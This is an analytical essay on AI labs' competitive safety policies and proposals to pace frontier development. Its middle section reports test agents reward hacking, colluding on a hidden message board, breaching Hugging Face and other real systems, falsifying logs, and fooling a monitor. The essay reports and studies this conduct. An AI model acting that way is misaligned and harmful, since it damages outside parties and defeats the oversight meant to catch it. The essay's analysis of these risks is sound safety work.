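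Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, if it is clearly ahead, to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This applies only to "highly capable" models, meant to cover systems that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic also promises to match them, delaying development if necessary.

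Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the argument for building first describes. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

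Google leaves more to judgement. When deciding whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it considers other public models. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" (Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Google may also accept security no better than what others apply to comparable models. It published this version ten days after the Mythos announcement, but it had considered competitors' models since 2025.

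The idea behind these provisions is sensible. If anyone can download a dangerous model, blocking the same requests on a rival's service may protect few people. Safeguards also use computing power, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to what a job requires. A company that drops such a safeguard because a competitor doesn't have one can use that computing power to train or run more models.

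One company's carelessness can put pressure on the rest. Suppose we scored safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI got 80 and a rival got 30. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival would still let it fall to 31, provided that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. The rule prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it does little to stop everyone's safeguards from drifting towards those of the least careful company.

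Williams and colleagues worry that small increases in risk could add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 10 per cent, and six companies each make a change that adds one percentage point. Each might call its own change negligible, but together they raise the chance to 16 per cent. A company may also relax its safeguards needlessly because it overestimates a rival's model or overlooks safeguards that the rival keeps secret.

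Competition can also improve safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

No company is publicly known to have used one of these provisions to lower a particular safeguard. But competition contributed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. A company executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

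Anthropic attributed this change of plan to its rivals. Competition became a reason not to stop partly because the company believed that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

Competition was not Anthropic's only reason for changing its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had also allowed Anthropic to withdraw commitments that competitors did not share. Removing a constraint does not prove that any developer sped up, and nothing Anthropic has published shows that it trained a particular model sooner because of the change.

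### How much of the speed comes from defence

Commercial demand is a simpler explanation for most of the acceleration in 2026. Programming tools sell well, and Anthropic's customers wanted the general improvements behind Mythos Preview's hacking ability anyway. The defensive rationale explains why Anthropic restricted the model and spent so much on Project Glasswing, but it explains much less about why the company trained the model.

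Investment and prestige also give companies reasons to keep up with rivals. Frontier developers need enormous sums for chips, and a company that falls behind will find it harder to raise the money. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it could not raise enough as a charity. Prestige may explain some of the timing of releases, since a company that releases a security model a week after its main competitor appears in the same headlines. 360 could also gain attention by comparing its tools with Mythos, whether or not they were as good.

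These motives are hard to separate, because a new model can serve both a company's safety goals and its sales. Decisions where the two conflict are the most informative. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave up training time in August, so concern about safety does affect what they do, but in both cases it led to more caution. If a company trained a dangerous model early, at a commercial loss, because defenders needed it, that would be strong evidence that defence causes acceleration, but there is no public example of a company doing this.

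The defensive rationale probably explains only a small part of how fast existing companies built models in 2026. It had a larger effect earlier, when it helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, though nobody can say how fast Google would have moved without them. It also makes slowing down harder to justify, because any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can see its own delay as dangerous.

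It is too early to be confident about whether defensive work has sped up China. If Beijing decided in the summer of 2026 to spend more on chips or to start a secret hacking programme because of Mythos, the results might not be visible until 2027 or later.

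## When the defender's own system does the damage

Building a powerful hacking model can harm outsiders even if nobody steals it and no rival speeds up. The developer has to train the model and test what it can do. In 2026, models from four American companies broke into other organisations' systems during this work, although no attacker was directing them and none of the companies intended the break-ins.

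### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case began on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted a large set of tests on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 software flaws. Each *agent*, a copy of a model working alone on a long task, had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. It meant to prevent most of them from reaching the internet or communicating with each other.

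ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks involve programs that cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in the process some found ways to reach each other and the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

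Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The agents were mainly trying to pass their test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each flag. They hoped data held at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flags, and OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of this improved the agents' scores.

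The agents also wrote about wanting to help their peers, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many recognised that the attack was wrong or outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, but at the height of the attack more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board took part.

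The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small falsified entries. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer and did not discuss deceiving people. This finding is uncertain because there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

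By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. They had earlier taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to discover the cause.

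OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not get a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it, and others soon began leaving notes too. An internal team saw some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

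### Claude in real systems

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. Each test asked Claude to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The security company Irregular had built all four tests.

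| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's database and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation |
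| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic initially described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and its instructions gave it some reason to think so. In September, Anthropic withdrew this judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

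Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its attack and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after reruns, because it kept attacking in most of them.

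Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

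Errors in Irregular's tests also affected two other developers. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that Gemini did no damage and stopped after determining that the companies were real, and that the incident was not misalignment. Anthropic had said something similar about its own models before it ran the experiments.

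One contractor's mistakes led to the cases at all three companies, so the cases are not independent evidence that developers cannot contain their models. They are better evidence of what models do once containment has failed.

### Why measuring the danger creates some of it

A defender tests a model to learn what an attacker could do with a comparable one. If a classifier blocks every request for an exploit, the test measures the classifier rather than the model's abilities. An attacker with stolen weights would not face that classifier, so the defender has to test the model without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off safeguards for this reason, as AISI did in its December network test. The developer therefore tells the least restrained version of its model to break into something and relies on the test environment's isolation to protect everyone else.

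A benchmark must also include tasks that the strongest models might fail, or it can't separate them, and it is often hard to tell a very difficult task from an impossible one. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The persistence that helps a model find an obscure flaw also keeps it searching when the only remaining options are outside the test.

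The number of tests also matters, because behaviour that is very rare in any one run can happen regularly at a large developer. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would produce about four more such runs. This estimate is rough, since four of the six runs came from the same faulty test.

Closing the accidental internet connections would prevent many of these cases, but testers sometimes want a connection for realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The risk also extends beyond hacking tests. The agent that left the first note at OpenAI was in ordinary training and was only trying to get a missing file.

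Developers can avoid part of the exposure, however. To measure hacking ability, they have to turn off the safeguards that block hacking, but they can leave monitoring on. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing.

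Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and raise no alarm. A different system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

### Was it a cheap lesson?

Supporters of building first can reply that this is how safety improves. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and developers learned about serious faults while their models could still do only limited harm. The developers have used some of what they learned. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop, and it expects staff to pause a run if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic simulated a faulty test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos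 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Another part of the reply is that researchers could not have learned this from weaker models. In his September essay, Amodei says that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The message board supports him, since its agents divided up work, recruited volunteers and handed projects on to successors, which a much weaker model could hardly have done.

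But the underlying faults were familiar. OpenAI's account describes an AI from a decade ago that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting the same targets, because this scored better than finishing the race. Anthropic had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. Weaker systems had shown what kind of fault to expect, but not how much damage it could do. Having a powerful model to study did not guarantee that developers would discover this in time either, since Anthropic's checks before releasing Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment this severe.

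Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, and he wants more time to study them. If he is right, safety research is a good reason to have today's models but not to rush to build the next ones.

He also warns against taking comfort in how little damage was done. He thinks a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe. Within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

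The expected damage is the chance of an incident multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose the July attack cost $10 million, an invented figure, and a repeat by stronger agents would cost $100 billion, or 10,000 times as much. The improvement from 80 to 30 per cent in Anthropic's simulation cuts the chance by less than a factor of three. OpenAI found that running ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software can make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. Even a hundredfold reduction in the chance would leave the expected damage 100 times higher than before, and better containment would have to provide the remaining hundredfold reduction.

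Amodei's forecast could be wrong, since it assumes that alignment will not improve much and that agents trying to pass a test would have some reason to take over the internet. The message board's most active coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing there that affected their tasks. But OpenAI saw some agents stop working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group, an aim with no obvious limit.

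The attack also ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest. We therefore cannot tell how far the agents would have gone without interruption.

People can learn from a mistake before it does much harm only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's earliest case happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

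### The added cost of building first

The risk of such accidents begins in training, so even a model that the developer never releases carries it, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The risk of accidents also remains when attackers are so close to the capability that building it first adds almost no risk of misuse.

If rivals are going to build the same capability anyway, they will run their own tests and have their own accidents, even if a careful developer has already had one. That developer can make rivals' tests safer by publishing what went wrong in its own. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to begin a review within two days. But this benefit depends on developers being open and on rivals paying attention.

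The risk of such damage is greatest under a policy of always staying ahead. Lending software maintainers an existing model requires little further testing of unfamiliar capabilities. But a developer that must always have a stronger model than attackers could have will repeat these tests with every generation, each time with a model that could do more damage if it got out. Much of that damage would fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in whether the tests went ahead.

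## Keeping a lead while slowing down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

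The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, which may help explain the endorsements. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so one that wants to slow down has reason to hope that somebody will make all of them do so.

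### Amodei's three steps

In the September essay that moved him towards pacing, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

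- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles to some of this, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves, so governments would have to help.
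- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

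### Waiting before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

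The law would also pace development more generally. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or blocking any model that passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in the technology-industry newsletter *AI*, lists these rules and points out that they amount to something close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run before anyone was in imminent danger.

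Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it. Amodei describes this as an experiment. The company also postponed *pretraining*, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic moved more staff into this work, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

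A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose the older model doubles the speed of research and the new one would multiply it by 2.2. Two weeks' work with the older model would take just under 13 days with the new one, so a two-week wait delays progress by little more than a day. If the new model would multiply the speed by ten, the same work would take less than three days, and the delay would be about 11 days. These multipliers are invented, but they illustrate that the rule causes little delay until a model appears that is far better than the last at building its successor.

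### Nine times the computing power

In September, Amodei wrote that the United States would keep its lead in AI under coordinated pacing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues in detail that the country could slow down without too much risk to its national security. He assumes that pacing is wise for safety and considers only that risk. His central claim is that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead in computing power, which he puts at nine to one.

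Computing power speeds up research because a company can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. The gain is smaller than the extra computing power, since some work cannot proceed until other work has finished. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. These figures fit a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of computing power:

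√3.5 ≈ 1.9.

If both companies devoted the same share of their computing power to research, the American one could match its counterpart's speed with 29 per cent of its research computing power (1 ÷ 3.5). It could use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it used twice as much for research as its counterpart, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 per cent left over. That would be pacing, since the company could go faster, but its lead would grow.

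Parrack also argues that the United States could field more defenders even if its models were no better than China's. At nine to one, it could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. The ratio rises further if China spends half its computing power on research and the United States only matches that amount. Counting China's total as 1:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 1 | 9 |
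| Spent on research | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left to run AI | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The United States would have 17 times as much left to run AI as China (8.5 ÷ 0.5), counting American research only once. If three American companies each used as much for research as all of China, the ratio would be 15 (7.5 ÷ 0.5).

Other estimates of the starting ratio are a little lower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. At seven to one, the United States would have 13 times as much left over, instead of 17 times, which hardly affects the argument.

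It matters more whether extra defenders can do the job. A sevenfold advantage would easily make up for a model that finds each flaw half as often, but not for flaws that the model cannot find at all or for a shortage of people to install patches. Private companies own most of the spare computing power. If they cut back on research, they would probably sell the capacity to customers, so somebody would have to pay to use it for defence.

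### When the advantage might fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its companies' computing power while the United States could not. Four Chinese companies of equal size would together have slightly more computing power than the leading American company (4 units against 3.5) and would do research about 7 per cent faster. The United States' national advantage in running AI would not change. The United States could also pool its resources, and its nine-to-one advantage would then make its research about three times as fast as China's under the square-root rule. The legal obstacles to coordination matter here because a government that forbids its companies to cooperate gives up much of its advantage.

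Another objection is that export controls on chips might fail. If China tripled its computing power while America's stayed the same, America would have only three times as much as China. The leading American company would then do research only about 8 per cent faster than its Chinese counterpart. After matching China's research, the United States would still have five times as much computing power as China left to run AI, so it would keep more of its advantage in the number of AIs it could run than in research speed.

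More efficient methods could have a similar effect without any extra chips, since a Chinese company that got twice as much from each chip would in effect have twice as many. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that Chinese developers are catching up despite having less computing power, partly by being more efficient.

The remaining objection is that the United States might slow down too much and fall behind by accident. Parrack's general answer to a shrinking lead is that the United States can regain ground through faster research. At 1.9 times China's speed, it would gain 0.9 months on China each month and make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But that ratio applies only if both sides have equally capable AI, and if the United States had fallen behind, its AI would be worse. If better models speed up research as much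 as METR found at Anthropic, China's better models could cancel much of the American advantage in chips. Losing the lead by accident is therefore more dangerous than it appears from the arithmetic alone, which is a reason to slow down in stages.

Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow a company down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier company might progress just as fast. This is plausible for one company that had a bad year, but OpenAI's delays are weak evidence about an industry in which other companies avoided such long interruptions.

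### How pacing changes the head start

When defenders build a dangerous AI first, slowing down changes how long they have before attackers catch up. They have less time if nobody else slows down, but may have much more if rivals also slow down, whether by agreement or because they have less to copy.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year. The table gives leads in months of progress at the original speed. The last column shows the share of flaws revealed by the leader's newest model that are still unrepaired when attackers get an equally capable model. It assumes the slow defenders from the earlier example, who repair half of their remaining flaws every 12 months.

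| What happens during the year | Lead at the end | Time until attackers catch up with that model | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 7 months | 7 months | 67% |
| Only the leader slows down | 1 month | 1 month | 94% |
| The rival loses a quarter of its speed because it has less to copy | 4 months | 5 months | 73% |
| Both work at half speed, and continue to | 7 months | 14 months | 45% |

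The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the risks of AI can disagree about pacing. A leader that slows down alone may have almost no head start left. If both sides slow down, the leader keeps the same advantage and defenders get twice as long to use it.

Slowing down has a benefit that the table leaves out, even if only the leader does it. During the slower year, the leader makes half as much progress, so its new models reveal fewer new flaws while maintainers work through the old ones. For an open-source project already months behind on fixes, this could help more than a longer lead.

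Slowing down also gives companies time to protect their weights, which Parrack thinks is necessary for the American lead to matter. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, so if Anthropic is the leader and China does not slow down, six weeks uses up between 15 and 23 per cent of it. The delay could still be worthwhile if better security prevented a theft that would end the lead at once.

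### Would it be a gift to China?

The most common objection to pacing is that it would help China. Wang argues that Americans need to settle their fears about AI and pull further ahead. The objection is strong if China's progress is entirely its own, because each month of American delay would then bring China a month closer.

But some of China's progress may depend on America's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American pacing would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking instead how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate capabilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those that depend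 on smuggled chips, distillation or spying. They think distillation deserves the most attention because its effect may be large and American companies could do a lot to prevent it.

An American slowdown would also slow China if distillation is the core of Chinese companies' strategy, as some US agencies say, but the US would lose more of its lead if those companies depend more on their own work, as Lambert thinks. The agencies should therefore worry less about slowing down than Lambert does. Few people in the debate seem to draw this conclusion from their view of distillation.

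### Who should hold the brake?

Other critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current ranking.

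The November essay answers part of this by giving the decisive powers to government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint, calling the plan "regulatory capture", in which a company helps write rules that keep out its competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would cover Anthropic but not a small start-up. But a challenger would face the full burden just as it caught up, when Anthropic would already have the staff to comply. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the thresholds without relying on the leading companies' advice.

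Amodei wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and to spread them through competition for staff and customers. He denies that its strategy is to finish a safe AI before anyone else finishes an unsafe one. He admits that spreading these practices works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and leading others to do the same. He doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth the race, since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

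Some critics want AI development to stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly doesn't help. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, he calculates, a 14-day wait after each would delay that point by 84 days. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months on the same assumptions. Both totals are upper limits, because research would continue during the wait. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

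Amodei still rejects a halt. Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he argues that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore mainly about how likely disaster is and whether one company could prevent it by stopping. If other developers continued at the same speed, stopping would remove only the risk from Anthropic's own models. It would also remove a source of methods and staff that help other developers move faster, a benefit companies rarely mention when explaining why they have to continue.

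### Laws and talks in December 2026

Congress had not turned Amodei's outline into law by early December. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. According to Parekh, Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would need the president's signature, and Washington had dismissed the September proposal as a hoax. One dispute is over *preemption*, or whether federal law should override state laws. The administration wants to curb state AI laws, while Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants to strengthen the safety laws that California and New York already have for frontier developers, and he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

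Most of the restraint is voluntary. The heads of the AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. On the day Amodei's November essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits.

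The United States and China have agreed on less. Around the Chinese leader's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The two governments also have a dialogue on AI. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to use it to write guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. A hotline could help stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country builds AI.

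An actual limit would be harder to agree on. Chinese critics have called pacing a Cold War tactic, and Amodei's version gives them some grounds, since he wants cooperation with China while keeping the export controls that hold it back. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. To get a mutual agreement, he thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would throttle China's progress. This might work if China believed the restrictions would end once it agreed, since otherwise it would have little reason to slow down.

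### Knowing that one is still ahead

A leader that slows down needs to know more about its rivals than one that goes as fast as it can. It first has to decide which capabilities it wants to lead in, by how much and for how long, which Bauschard found missing from Amodei's case. For defending software, a useful goal might be that defenders have a model that can break into hardened networks, and six months to test their own networks with it, before any attacker has an equal one.

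The leader would then have to estimate the strength of its rivals' best unreleased models. Testing published ones, as AISI does with Chinese models, gives only a minimum. Even good public evidence leaves wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. If defenders need six months and the leader's estimate of its rival could be off by three months either way, the leader would need a measured lead of nine months to be safe. With a measured lead of seven, it would have no time to spare for slowing down. Better intelligence about rivals could therefore help the leader slow down as much as a longer lead would.

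Counting rivals' chips is easier than measuring their capabilities. The leader would need to know how many chips its rivals have, including any they smuggle in or rent abroad, and roughly how many they use for research. It would also need to watch how much its rivals slow down when it does, which is the best available test of how far they depend on copying. Finally, it would need to be confident that nobody had stolen its weights, because a thief would have no reason to reveal the theft.

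Companies at home are easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

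Such audits could show whether American companies were keeping to the agreed pace, but not whether China was catching up. Inspectors could use the same method in China if Beijing allowed it, but both sides would have to admit them to the data centres they most want to keep secret. Until then, the leader would need to decide in advance how small its estimated lead may become before it speeds up again, and check the estimate often enough to act in time. Because training a frontier model takes months, waiting until its rival had caught up would be too late.
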